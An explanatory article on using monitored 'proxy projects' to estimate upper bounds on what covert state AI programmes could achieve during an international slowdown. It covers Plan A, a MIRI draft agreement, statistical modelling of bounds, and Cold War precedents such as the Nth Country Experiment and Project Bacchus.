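# Proxy projects for estimating what hidden AI programmes could achieve during a slowdown

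## Why a slowdown leaves the question of hidden programmes open

A proxy project is a monitored AI research effort with roughly the resources that a suspected secret programme might have. Its operators watch how far it gets and use the result to estimate how far the secret programme could have got. The estimate plus a margin for error can serve as an upper bound. The idea is part of the debate over whether rival states, especially the United States and China, could agree to slow the race to more powerful AI without each fearing that the other is carrying on in secret. There is no known proxy project for AI so far.

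In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja, both researchers at the Center for AI Safety, describe what they call whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of what the computers are doing. This would reveal a great deal about those companies, but nothing about a laboratory the inspectors have never heard of. For hidden projects, which they treat as the "remaining priority", Choussat and Khoja propose getting production and sales records from the chip makers, comparing them with the chips in visible projects, and checking satellite images and electricity use as well. At best, this shows how many chips are missing. It doesn't show what somebody could do with those chips in two years, or in ten, and the safe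 length of a slowdown depends on that.

A slowdown agreement is a deal between states to limit how fast AI capabilities advance, for instance by capping the size of training runs. A declared project is AI development that its owners report and inspectors check under the deal, such as a company training its next model in a registered data centre. A hidden programme is AI development that one party conceals from the others. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, said his team had worked through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party runs smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. A hidden programme could also sit inside a declared data centre, as a training run logged as customer traffic.

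AI chips come in many models, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as 2 H100e. Developers also gain from algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets them reach the same capability with less compute (computing work). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the historical trend as a threefold saving each year. At that rate, a model that once took nine months of a cluster's time would take one month two years later. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. On the same trend, a hidden programme that never got another chip would still have nine times its original effective compute after two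 years, so freezing its supply of chips would not stop its progress.

### Plan A

Two proposals describe a slowdown in enough detail to show where a hidden programme would fit. One is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, the slowdown the group would like to see, and presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours, the group gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

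Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how its slowdown works in *Introducing Plan A*. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side may audit. Both governments then cap the capability of AI companies' models and raise the cap together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when models match the best human experts. Work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, restarts around 2040, or later if researchers still cannot make such systems reliably do what people intend.

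During the slowdown, companies can still legally train models below the ceiling, sell them and run huge numbers of copies. Kokotajlo expects so much growth that the scenario's governments limit it to about one doubling of the economy a year. The deal forbids an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster and faster.

The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and assumes that each side would put the rest to the worst possible use. *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's calculation that a hidden programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. In the interview, Kokotajlo sees little threat from leftover chips within a couple of years, but thinks that over decades they would be enough for "all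 sorts of things".

He also argues that anyone who believes 100,000 hidden chips could reach superintelligence in two years should fear the present race more than cheating, because the big companies have far more chips and could get there in months. This seems a good reason to sign a deal, but it is less reassuring once the deal is in force. The declared projects then move at an agreed pace and stop improving from the mid-2030s, while a hidden programme has no such limit. The declared projects' lead protects everyone at the start, but it shrinks with each year of the pause.

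Plan A's timeline also depends in good part on the estimate of a decade or more. Alexander gives this estimate as one reason the parties must finish their work within a decade or two, along with the short life of many arms control treaties and the steady improvement of chips and methods. The estimate comes from a model, and nobody has checked it against a real programme of that size.

### The MIRI draft agreement

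The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence altogether. Its draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that make up training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods. Smaller runs are unrestricted, but nobody may keep more than 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or undermine the inspections. People may keep using today's models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars remain legal. The halt could last for decades.

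An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent of that rate, a legal cluster of sixteen H100s would need 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. A hidden cluster of 100,000, the number Kokotajlo mentions in passing, would cross the upper limit in about seven hours. A state with such a cluster could therefore train a model that the agreement forbids to everyone else within a day, and could continue training beyond the limit.

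Forbidden research would add to the gain. Scher and colleagues defend the research ban on the grounds that when the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch. Starting from 16 H100e, that size drops below a single chip within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

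Those figures describe an open, worldwide field with many thousands of researchers and plenty of chips. A secret team of a few hundred people, cut off from its peers, would presumably move more slowly. Nobody has measured how much more slowly, and a proxy project would try to estimate this.

The same hidden programme would probably matter more under the MIRI draft than under Plan A. Plan A lets the declared projects advance for years, so a hidden programme would have to progress faster than they do to overtake them. The draft halts the declared projects, so any progress beyond the existing frontier would put the hidden programme ahead. However, it would also have less to copy under the draft, because the declared projects would no longer produce frontier research, whereas Plan A would have them publish their methods and the logs of their research data centres. Scher and colleagues concede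 that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building it themselves. To do more than guess, leaders would need some estimate of how far the covert project could have got.

### Who might not cooperate

The most capable cheat is a state that has signed the deal. It can hide chips before the deal takes effect, move staff who already know the best methods out of declared projects, and use its own security services to keep the secret. Plan A assumes that the US and China do not trust each other at all and that each will defect as far as it can.

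A state outside the agreement has broken no promise and may not bother to hide its programme, but inspectors have no right to enter. The two proposals disagree about how much this matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused without global enforcement, they estimate that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions, and as a last resort action to disrupt the offending project. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that bringing in other countries is a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since none of them can do much with AI by itself. Both positions depend on where the chips and chip factories are today, and other states would have time to change that during a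 slowdown of ten years or more.

Private groups, whether companies, criminal organisations or small teams of enthusiasts, have the least compute. Kokotajlo sees no need to search for laptops or a start-up's few servers, because he estimates that large data centres hold about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress. But the danger private groups pose grows with time. Alexander warns that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement between mistrustful states can hold, since anyone might be hiding a few scattered machines. A private group might also steal a finished model instead of training one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have had a similar risk in mind in May 2026, when he said that Washington and Beijing wanted to keep such models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote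 AI governance*.

A proxy project with the chips and staff of a cheating superpower would greatly overstate what a private group could do, while one modelled on a private group would not show what the superpower could do.

### Secret advance and open withdrawal

A party can also leave the agreement openly and use its declared data centres to race, without needing hidden chips. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is one year away from superintelligence when it signs in 2029 but, after several more years of building data centres, might be one month away by 2033. Plan A would let each side destroy what the other has built since the deal began. Chips could stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code, or each country could put its new data centres on neutral ground or near the other country, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Scher and colleagues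 also distinguish open violations from covert ones. Their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on export controls and enforcement, and they acknowledge the objection that a country that keeps its chips could break out quickly.

A proxy project imitates a small, concealed effort, so it does not address open withdrawal, the outcome of which depends on the size of the declared data centres and on the response window, the time other states have to act. A state could also combine secrecy with withdrawal by developing better methods in secret on a few thousand chips, then withdrawing and running those methods on all the chips it owns. A proxy might show how good the methods could have become, but not what they could do at a hundred times the scale.

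### Where politics stands in late 2026

No slowdown agreement exists, and Washington and Beijing have announced nothing that resembles one. Choussat and Khoja report that on 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. It asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to open a dialogue on AI and discussed it again in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's announcement that the new forum would meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed the November round and a channel for reporting AI incidents.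 On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue, were setting up the channel, and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. None of these accounts mentions caps on training, mutual inspections or a count of chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An incident channel would also reveal little about hidden programmes, because it carries news of accidents and attacks, which a secret programme that runs smoothly does not produce.

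## How a monitored proxy project would work

The proxy project has no settled origin or name. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations, but none involves imitating the suspected programme. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up lists research that the group would like others to take on. The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects, and the list includes better modelling of such projects and new ways to prevent, deter or detect them, but not imitating one. The closest wording comes from Scher and colleagues, whose possible conditions for ending a halt include "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". But that project would advance frontier AI on everyone's behalf, whereas a proxy project would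 show what a given number of chips and people can do in a given time.

The idea predates AI, since weapons scientists have imitated programmes they could not see. But there is no known design for an AI version, so its operators would have to work out the procedure from the project's purpose.

### From missing chips to a bound

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors cannot account for 50,000 H100e. The operators would first estimate how many chips and researchers a hidden programme could have, when it could have started, and what code, data and models its team could have brought along. Chips are probably the easiest to count, but even that estimate would span a wide range. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody actively concealed them, but could not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The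 operators would therefore plan for the upper part of the range. The start date matters too, because a hidden programme that began a year before the deal would be a year ahead of a proxy that opened on the day of signing.

They then give a monitored team at least the same resources. They put the chips in a data centre that all parties can inspect and give the team the models and code that the hidden team probably has.

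From then on the team tries to make its AI as capable as possible, as fast as possible, which requires an exemption from the agreement. With 50,000 H100s, it would pass the upper training limit in the MIRI draft within a day. Under Plan A, it could build models up to the ceiling on declared models without special permission, but a hidden programme matters most when its models exceed that ceiling, so the proxy's models would have to exceed it too. The parties would be funding work they forbid everyone else to do, and would have to guard the results against theft.

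Outside testers examine the proxy's models on dates fixed in advance, say every three months, so that nobody can pick a flattering moment. Their work includes elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, for example by giving it better tools or more time to think. They repeat the same tests each time and add harder ones when a model gets nearly everything right. Plotting the results gives a curve of capability over time for a programme of known size.

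The operators add a margin to this curve, unless they have already built one in by giving the team extra chips. They then report a conditional statement, for example that if the hidden programme began no earlier than January 2030 and never had more than 50,000 H100e, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that its best model has passed a named level. This does not show whether a hidden programme exists.

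The level is hard to choose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, wants any condition for states to relax a limit on AI to be unambiguous and capture the real risk, but observes that these aims generally conflict. A score on a fixed test is easy to agree on, but a hidden programme could become dangerous in a way the test misses. A panel of experts might notice the danger, but the parties could dispute the panel's judgement.

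### The assumptions behind the bound

A proxy project can put an upper bound on what a hidden programme could achieve only if it matches or exceeds that programme in compute, ideas, staff and freedom of method, and if its results are measured honestly. A bound that is too low leads states to believe they have more time than they do, while one that is too high may lead them to spend money on a nonexistent threat or abandon a deal that was working.

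The first assumption is that the proxy has at least as much compute as the hidden programme. The bound is too low if the hidden programme has more compute than the proxy, and too high if it has less. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author of the scenario, reports a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. A median is a poor target for a proxy, because a proxy of that size would be too small in half of the cases the estimate allows for.

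It is harder to give the proxy the same access to ideas as the hidden programme. The bound is too low if the hidden programme has stolen methods or model weights that the proxy lacks. It is too high if the proxy's researchers come straight from the declared projects and know things that never reached the hidden team. How much the proxy should know depends on how open the agreement makes research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38 per cent of all progress would leak to covert projects in a usable form if companies had to publish their training code and algorithms. The estimate falls to 24 per cent if selected auditors see the code and pass on only agreed information, and to 7 per cent if the auditors are almost completely isolated. These are rough personal estimates, but a proxy's operators would need a figure of this kind to decide what to put in its library.

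Comparable staff may be scarce. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. A state could order some of the best into a secret programme, while the proxy would have to persuade people to leave declared projects for work that may stay secret. The bound is too low if the hidden team is better than the proxy's, and too high if the hidden programme can take only people whose disappearance nobody would notice. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Staff quality would then depend mostly on which models each team has and how many copies it can run, so the assumption about staff would largely merge with those about compute and ideas.

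The proxy also needs the same freedom of method as a hidden programme. Companies in a verified slowdown could agree to give up some efficient techniques for the sake of safety, such as models that reason in a form humans cannot read, and make up the loss with extra compute. A hidden programme need not do so, so the bound is too low if the proxy has to give up these techniques or clear each experiment with a committee. Secrecy also hinders a hidden team, which may have to spread its chips over several sites, disguise its electricity use and do without outside advice. A proxy that works in one well-run data centre avoids these handicaps, which raises the bound. Operators could copy the handicaps at little risk, but copying the hidden team's freedom means letting the proxy do things that the parties consider unsafe.

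Finally, somebody has to measure the proxy's progress honestly and competently. A government that wants to leave the deal gains from exaggerated results, which make the bound too high, and one that wants to keep the deal gains from understated results, which make it too low, so both have a motive to interfere. Even if nobody interferes, weak elicitation can make the bound too low, but not too high, because a model cannot perform above its actual ability in a test.

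Operators can correct for some of these mismatches afterwards if they know the direction and rough size of each. But mismatches in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. A proxy with twice the hidden programme's chips and half its stolen ideas might produce an estimate that is too high or too low.

### Why an equal twin gives an estimate and not a bound

Even if every assumption held exactly, the hidden programme might still get further than the proxy project, because research depends partly on luck. One team may try the right idea two years before another team with the same chips and equally good people. We can estimate the size of this problem with simple probability. Unless a source is named, the figures in this part are calculations from stated assumptions, not published findings.

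If the results of n proxy projects and m hidden programmes are independent draws from the same distribution, and ties never happen, each of the n + m is equally likely to have the best result. The probability that a hidden programme does best is therefore m/(n + m), whatever the shape of the distribution. With one proxy and one hidden programme, that is 50 per cent. With one hidden programme, three proxies reduce it to 25 per cent and 19 reduce it to 5 per cent. With two hidden programmes and one proxy, it is 67 per cent.

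Giving the proxy more resources is a cheaper way to lower the odds that the hidden programme does better. Suppose the hidden programme's result is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the typical spread between teams with equal resources. Extra chips or staff raise the proxy's mean to μ + d and leave its spread the same. The hidden programme's result minus the proxy's then has mean −d and standard deviation s√2. The hidden programme does better when this difference is above zero, which has probability Φ(−d/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Lowering that probability to 5 per cent requires d/(s√2) to be 1.645, which makes d about 2.3s. Adding a fixed margin of 2.3s to the result of a proxy with equal resources has the same effect.

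The calculation so far applies only if the two teams' luck is independent. In practice, both may start from the same published papers and the same stolen model, in which case they will tend to succeed or get stuck together. If r is the correlation between their results, the standard deviation of the difference between those results falls to s√(2(1 − r)), so a given lead gives more protection.

| Proxy's lead (d) | Hidden programme wins, independent results | Hidden programme wins, correlation of 0.5 |
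|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5s | 36% | 31% |
| 1s | 24% | 16% |
| 1.5s | 14% | 7% |
| 2s | 8% | 2% |
| 2.3s | 5% | 1% |

Correlation between a proxy team and the hidden team doesn't change the 50 per cent in the top row. Two equal teams that share most of their methods will finish closer together, but each is still equally likely to finish first. But if three proxy teams come from the same companies and share habits that the hidden team doesn't have, they behave more like one team, and the 25 per cent rises back towards 50.

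The compute needed for a lead of 2.3s depends on the research elasticity, the exponent that relates research speed to compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes an elasticity of 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles the speed. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. That best guess implies an elasticity of about 0.78. If equally equipped teams typically differ in speed by a factor of 1.5, counted as one s on a logarithmic scale, the proxy has to be 2.6 times as fast as the hidden programme. It would need 6.6 times the hidden programme's compute at an elasticity of 0.5, or 3.4 times at 0.78.

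The weak point of the calculation is the factor of 1.5, which is invented, since nobody has measured s for AI programmes of this kind. The normal distribution is also optimistic because it makes very large surprises rare, while AI research has sometimes advanced in jumps, as it did with the transformer. If a hidden team has even a small chance of a discovery on that scale, the true risk at 2.3s is above 5 per cent.

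### One team or several

With several teams, the operators could roughly estimate s, which they could not do with one. The first few teams add the most. If outcomes are normally distributed, the standard formula for predicting one further outcome sets a 95 per cent upper bound at the teams' average plus a multiple of the spread observed between them. With two teams the multiple is 7.7, which makes the bound nearly useless. It falls to 3.4 with three teams and 2.3 with five. The formula assumes that the proxies vary as much among themselves as the hidden programme varies from them, so the operators would want teams with different backgrounds and would have to stop them from sharing information with each other.

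But adding a second or third team leaves fewer chips for the first. Suppose the operators have three times the hidden programme's compute. If they ran three equal twins, the hidden programme would have a 25 per cent chance of beating them all. If they gave everything to one team instead, the chance would be 17 per cent, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and a typical speed difference of 1.5 between teams. If teams typically differ by a factor of 2, that chance rises to 29 per cent, slightly worse than with three twins. The better use of the chips therefore depends on the spread, which the operators can learn only by running several teams. Starting with three or more small teams and merging them later seems reasonable, although the merged team would again be a single draw.

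A proxy could run continuously or in periodic sprints. In a sprint, a fresh team might get three months each year to see how far it can go with current public knowledge. This costs less and leaves fewer dangerous models in storage. Each sprint also starts afresh, so one bad decision in the first year doesn't weaken every later result. However, a hidden programme accumulates unpublished methods, trained models and experience. A team that restarts from public knowledge each year would have none of these, so its bound would fall further behind the hidden programme over time. For a ten-year pause, the continuous version looks much safer, perhaps with an occasional sprint by outsiders to check whether the main team has missed something.

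The proxy's size also affects how much warning it gives. A matched proxy shows roughly where the hidden programme is today, so if the proxy reaches a dangerous level, the hidden programme may have done so already, leaving other states no time to respond. A deliberately over-resourced proxy gets there first. Suppose a hidden programme would take 36 months to reach some milestone, and the proxy has ten times its compute. If the AI Futures Project's sixfold estimate carries over to programmes of this size, the proxy arrives after 6 months and gives 30 months' warning. With an elasticity of 0.5, it arrives after about 11 months and gives 25. These figures are averages, and bad luck could shorten the warning. A larger proxy would also produce more advanced models, and if the hidden programme stole one, the warning would shrink or disappear.

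The operators could also run two proxies that differ only in the outside information they receive, a controlled comparison that no other approach would allow. One team might work with what its members knew on the first day, while the other also receives everything that the declared projects publish and a plausible selection of stolen material. If both have the same chips and comparable staff, the gap between their results would roughly measure how much leakage helps, though with one team on each side it would be hard to tell the effect of leakage from luck.

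### Other ways to judge a hidden programme

A spy with access to the hidden programme's own test results would be better than any proxy project, but such access is rare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that models a developer keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to judge for capability than models it has released. It suggests breaking into the hidden programme's computers or using human sources, such as spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities. It rates the feasibility of breaking in as medium, which it defines as one to three years of work.

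Scher thinks secret AI research would be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. His suggestions for finding covert projects include rewarding whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does. It gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows any member to demand an inspection of any site and no state to refuse, though no member has used that right so far.

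Methods like these might reveal a programme and the number of its chips, and a proxy could then be used to estimate the programme's capability from that number. The proxy would also give the parties evidence that they can examine together, whereas a government with a good source inside a rival's programme is unlikely to show the rival how it knows. In turn, if intelligence officers learn that the hidden team has doubled its chips or dropped a line of research, the proxy's operators can make the same change.

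Statistical models are much cheaper, and several already exist. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper tests this theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and in the same way in both families. This is some evidence for the link between training compute and capability. But the members of a family share their methods, so the comparison is little help in estimating how fast a small, isolated team would invent new methods.

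Gan's model deals more directly with a country that advances in secret. The follower's monthly progress comes from its own research and from what it learns from the leader. What it learns is proportional to the gap between them, so it learns less as it catches up. In his main example, the follower begins six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower began its secret advance in the 24th month of the pause, it would close the same gap in only 5.74 months, because compute would have continued to grow. If the follower had as much compute as the leader at the start, it would need 4.4 months instead of 12.

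Gan says these numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of what any country can do. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose the other values to fit, and the 81 per cent follows from that choice. In the model, the follower's research capacity doubles every year. That might fit a state that secretly uses its declared data centres for research, but not a team with a fixed stock of smuggled chips. A proxy without outside help would supply a measured value for the follower's own research, and one with access to leaks would supply a value for the rest. Fewer of the numbers would then rest on judgement, and the formula itself could stay the same.

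A real team would also run into difficulties that modellers leave out. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* describes a model of a company that has lost nine tenths of its compute. The model lets each newly discovered method improve training runs that finished years earlier, although a real company would have to retrain to benefit from the discovery, with only a tenth as much compute. It also treats all AI progress as one continuous training run, whereas real developers sometimes start from scratch. Both simplifications favour the smaller project, so the true slowdown is probably greater than the model's estimate. A proxy team would have to do its own retraining, so its results would include the delay. But it would take two years to find out what two years of research can achieve, while a model can give an estimate for 2040 in an afternoon. States would also need models to extend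 the proxy's curve beyond the present.

The last alternative is to watch small declared laboratories that already have about as many chips as a hidden programme might. There may be a dozen or more, they cost the parties almost nothing, and the differences between them would give a first idea of s before anyone has hired a proxy team. Small laboratories can also make important discoveries. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed less than 8 H100e for around half of them. But he adds that several of the most consequential innovations work differently at large and small scales, so a laboratory with few chips may not recognise what it has found.

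Such laboratories have customers, investors and products to maintain, and few put every chip and researcher into raw capability for years. After an agreement they would be even less like a hidden programme, because they would obey its rules. Scher expects a ban on frontier research to cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. A bound based on laboratories under such a ban would be far too low. Under Plan A, which lets companies continue up to a ceiling, laboratories would remain informative for longer, but they would not show what is possible above it. To learn that, the parties would need a team permitted to exceed the ceiling.

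## Earlier projects that imitated a hidden weapons programme

American agencies have at least three times had supervised teams do part of the work of a secret weapons programme. In the 1960s a nuclear weapons laboratory asked newly qualified physicists to design a nuclear bomb. In the late 1990s the Pentagon assembled a mock germ factory, and the CIA built part of a germ bomb. The nuclear project is the most similar to a proxy project and has left the fullest records.

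### The Nth Country Experiment

At the start of 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and intelligence analysts called the question of who might be next the "Nth country problem". President Kennedy had warned a year earlier that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025). In spring 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how hard it would be for a small state to design a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes the question as whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do it using only unclassified information.

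Since the Second World War, many people had believed that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. James Frank, a senior Livermore weapons designer, thought that passing on understanding was much harder than passing on blueprints and at least as important. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that nobody had looked closely at the minimum a country would need to build a bomb.

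Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in unrelated parts of physics and worked on it half time. Robert Selden joined them full time in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team submitted its final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Almost half of that went into reports and other paperwork, so the design itself took just over one and a half person-years.

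The team could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments that used only openly available techniques. A committee of Livermore staff oversaw the work but communicated with the team only in writing, to avoid what Dobson and colleagues call "such well known security leaks as raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Support staff answered exactly what the physicists asked and volunteered nothing, which Frank compared to confirming that a road goes to Boston without telling the traveller he is heading the other way. Frank accepted that this might hold the team back and that a real Nth country would work differently. An AI proxy would need similar rules if people from declared projects supervised it, because an expert's reaction to a proposed experiment can show whether it is worth running.

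Livermore never built the bomb, but in April 1967 its test group told the physicists how it would have performed. Frank later told Dobson that the explosion would have been of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. Dobson and Selden briefed the CIA, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and others until the summer of 1968. The laboratory classified almost everything about the project except that the team had succeeded using only open sources. The National Security Archive names no policy that changed as a result of the project.

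### What the success proved

The National Security Archive's summary says the experiment found that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. This claims more than the experiment showed, because Livermore deliberately left out the production of nuclear material, engineering, manufacture and political obstacles. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury" ruled that the country could afford only one kind of fissile material (the material that sustains a nuclear chain reaction), but nobody had to obtain any.

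The experiment left out production of the fissile material. An appendix to the team's report put the cost of the plant at about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Running the plant for a year would have taken roughly a hundred times as much labour as the whole design project. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) still ranked access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The experiment did undermine the belief that secrecy about design was a strong barrier in its own right, so governments that relied on small states not knowing enough had to rely on controlling the material instead.

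Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Livermore selected its postdoctoral researchers strictly, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. This hardly weakens the finding, because a state that wanted a bomb would also choose its people carefully.

The team's motives matter more. The physicists chose the more difficult of two kinds of bomb, partly because they found it more interesting, and admitted that they could have finished the other kind much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that this was a natural choice for a scientist, but that the country's government might have preferred quick results. An AI proxy could have the same problem if its researchers preferred inventing an elegant new method to copying a dull one that already worked. The proxy would then progress more slowly than a hidden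 programme with the same chips, and the bound on what the hidden programme could achieve would be too low.

Someone at the briefings asked what Livermore would have done if the experiment had failed. One team's success shows that a task is possible, but a failure would have shown only that these physicists did not manage it in the time they had. Livermore had planned for one year, but the physicists did not finish their first complete design until the end of 1965, more than a year and a half after starting. Selden recalled that they "kept underestimating the time". If the laboratory had stopped on schedule, it might have concluded that the open literature was not enough.

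A slowdown would depend mainly on this weaker kind of evidence. States would be reassured if a proxy project had not yet reached a dangerous level, and would have to decide how much reassurance was justified. The Nth Country Experiment is therefore a better precedent for using a proxy to show that a hidden programme could be dangerous than for using one to rule that out.

### A known bomb and an unknown level

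The physicists pointed out that, unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they knew a bomb was possible and could draw on twenty years of published physics. Their examiners also had an advantage, because Livermore had designed many weapons and could judge this one on paper.

A hidden AI programme would be in a similar position while it was catching up with the declared projects. Its staff would know that others had reached the level they were aiming for, and they could read whatever those projects had published. A proxy's operators could copy Livermore's method almost directly by choosing an existing model, giving a team a fixed number of chips and no inside help, and measuring how long the team took to match that model.

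The comparison fails once the hidden programme passes the declared frontier. Nobody has built the systems that worry the parties most, so the proxy team would have no finished example to guide it and no examiner who knows the answer. The proxy would also have to keep running. Livermore was testing whether a small team could design a bomb at all, which one success could settle, but a hidden AI programme keeps improving, so an estimate made in 2030 would be out of date by 2031.

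An AI team would also have to train models, not just design them on paper, because researchers cannot reliably tell what a new training method will achieve until they have used it to train one.

Compute is the AI counterpart of fissile material. Livermore could leave fissile material out of its project because its physicists didn't need it for their work. AI researchers find better methods largely by running experiments on chips, so leaving compute out of an AI proxy would remove much of what the proxy is supposed to measure.

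Compute also differs from fissile material in having no natural minimum. A state with half the material for a bomb can't build one, but halving a programme's chips only makes its model weaker or later. A proxy with the wrong number of chips would therefore still produce a believable result that didn't reveal the mistake, so its operators would need a separate estimate of how many chips a hidden programme would have.

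### Project Bacchus

In 1998 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, began to imitate a small biological weapons plant to learn how difficult and costly it would be to set one up, and whether it would give off "signatures", signs that an outsider could detect. According to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* (Leitenberg, 2004), the agency also tested whether it could buy the parts and build the plant without other governments, international bodies or even other American agencies noticing.

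The team worked in a disused recreation hall on the Nevada Test Site, where the US used to test nuclear weapons. It bought commercial equipment, spent about $1.6 million and ran two tests with harmless substitutes for germs, in November 1999 and August 2000. These details come from AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001), whose reporter toured the site with Linda Ritchie, an agency spokeswoman who would not disclose how many people had worked there.

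Only part of the outcome is public. Pentagon officials told the *New York Times* that the project showed how easily a terrorist group or rogue state could build such a plant (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*). Ritchie thought that someone without technical training would find it difficult. She refused to say whether the tests had found any signatures, so outsiders cannot tell whether inspectors would have had a chance of finding the plant.

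The location also made the work easier. *Nevada Test Site*, a page on the GlobalSecurity website, says the agency chose a closed part of the site for its security. Real plotters would have had to worry about neighbours and police, which might have made their work slower or more expensive. Bacchus tested the purchase of equipment under fairly realistic conditions, but it can't have tested how the fear of arrest would affect the work.

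An AI proxy could also test how easily a hidden programme would be detected, as Bacchus did. Inspectors could record the electricity use, waste heat and deliveries of a data centre of known size, then look for the same pattern elsewhere. A separate team could try to buy chips without anyone noticing. Both exercises would help inspectors judge how large a programme they might have missed, though neither would show what it could achieve.

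### Clear Vision and the treaty dispute

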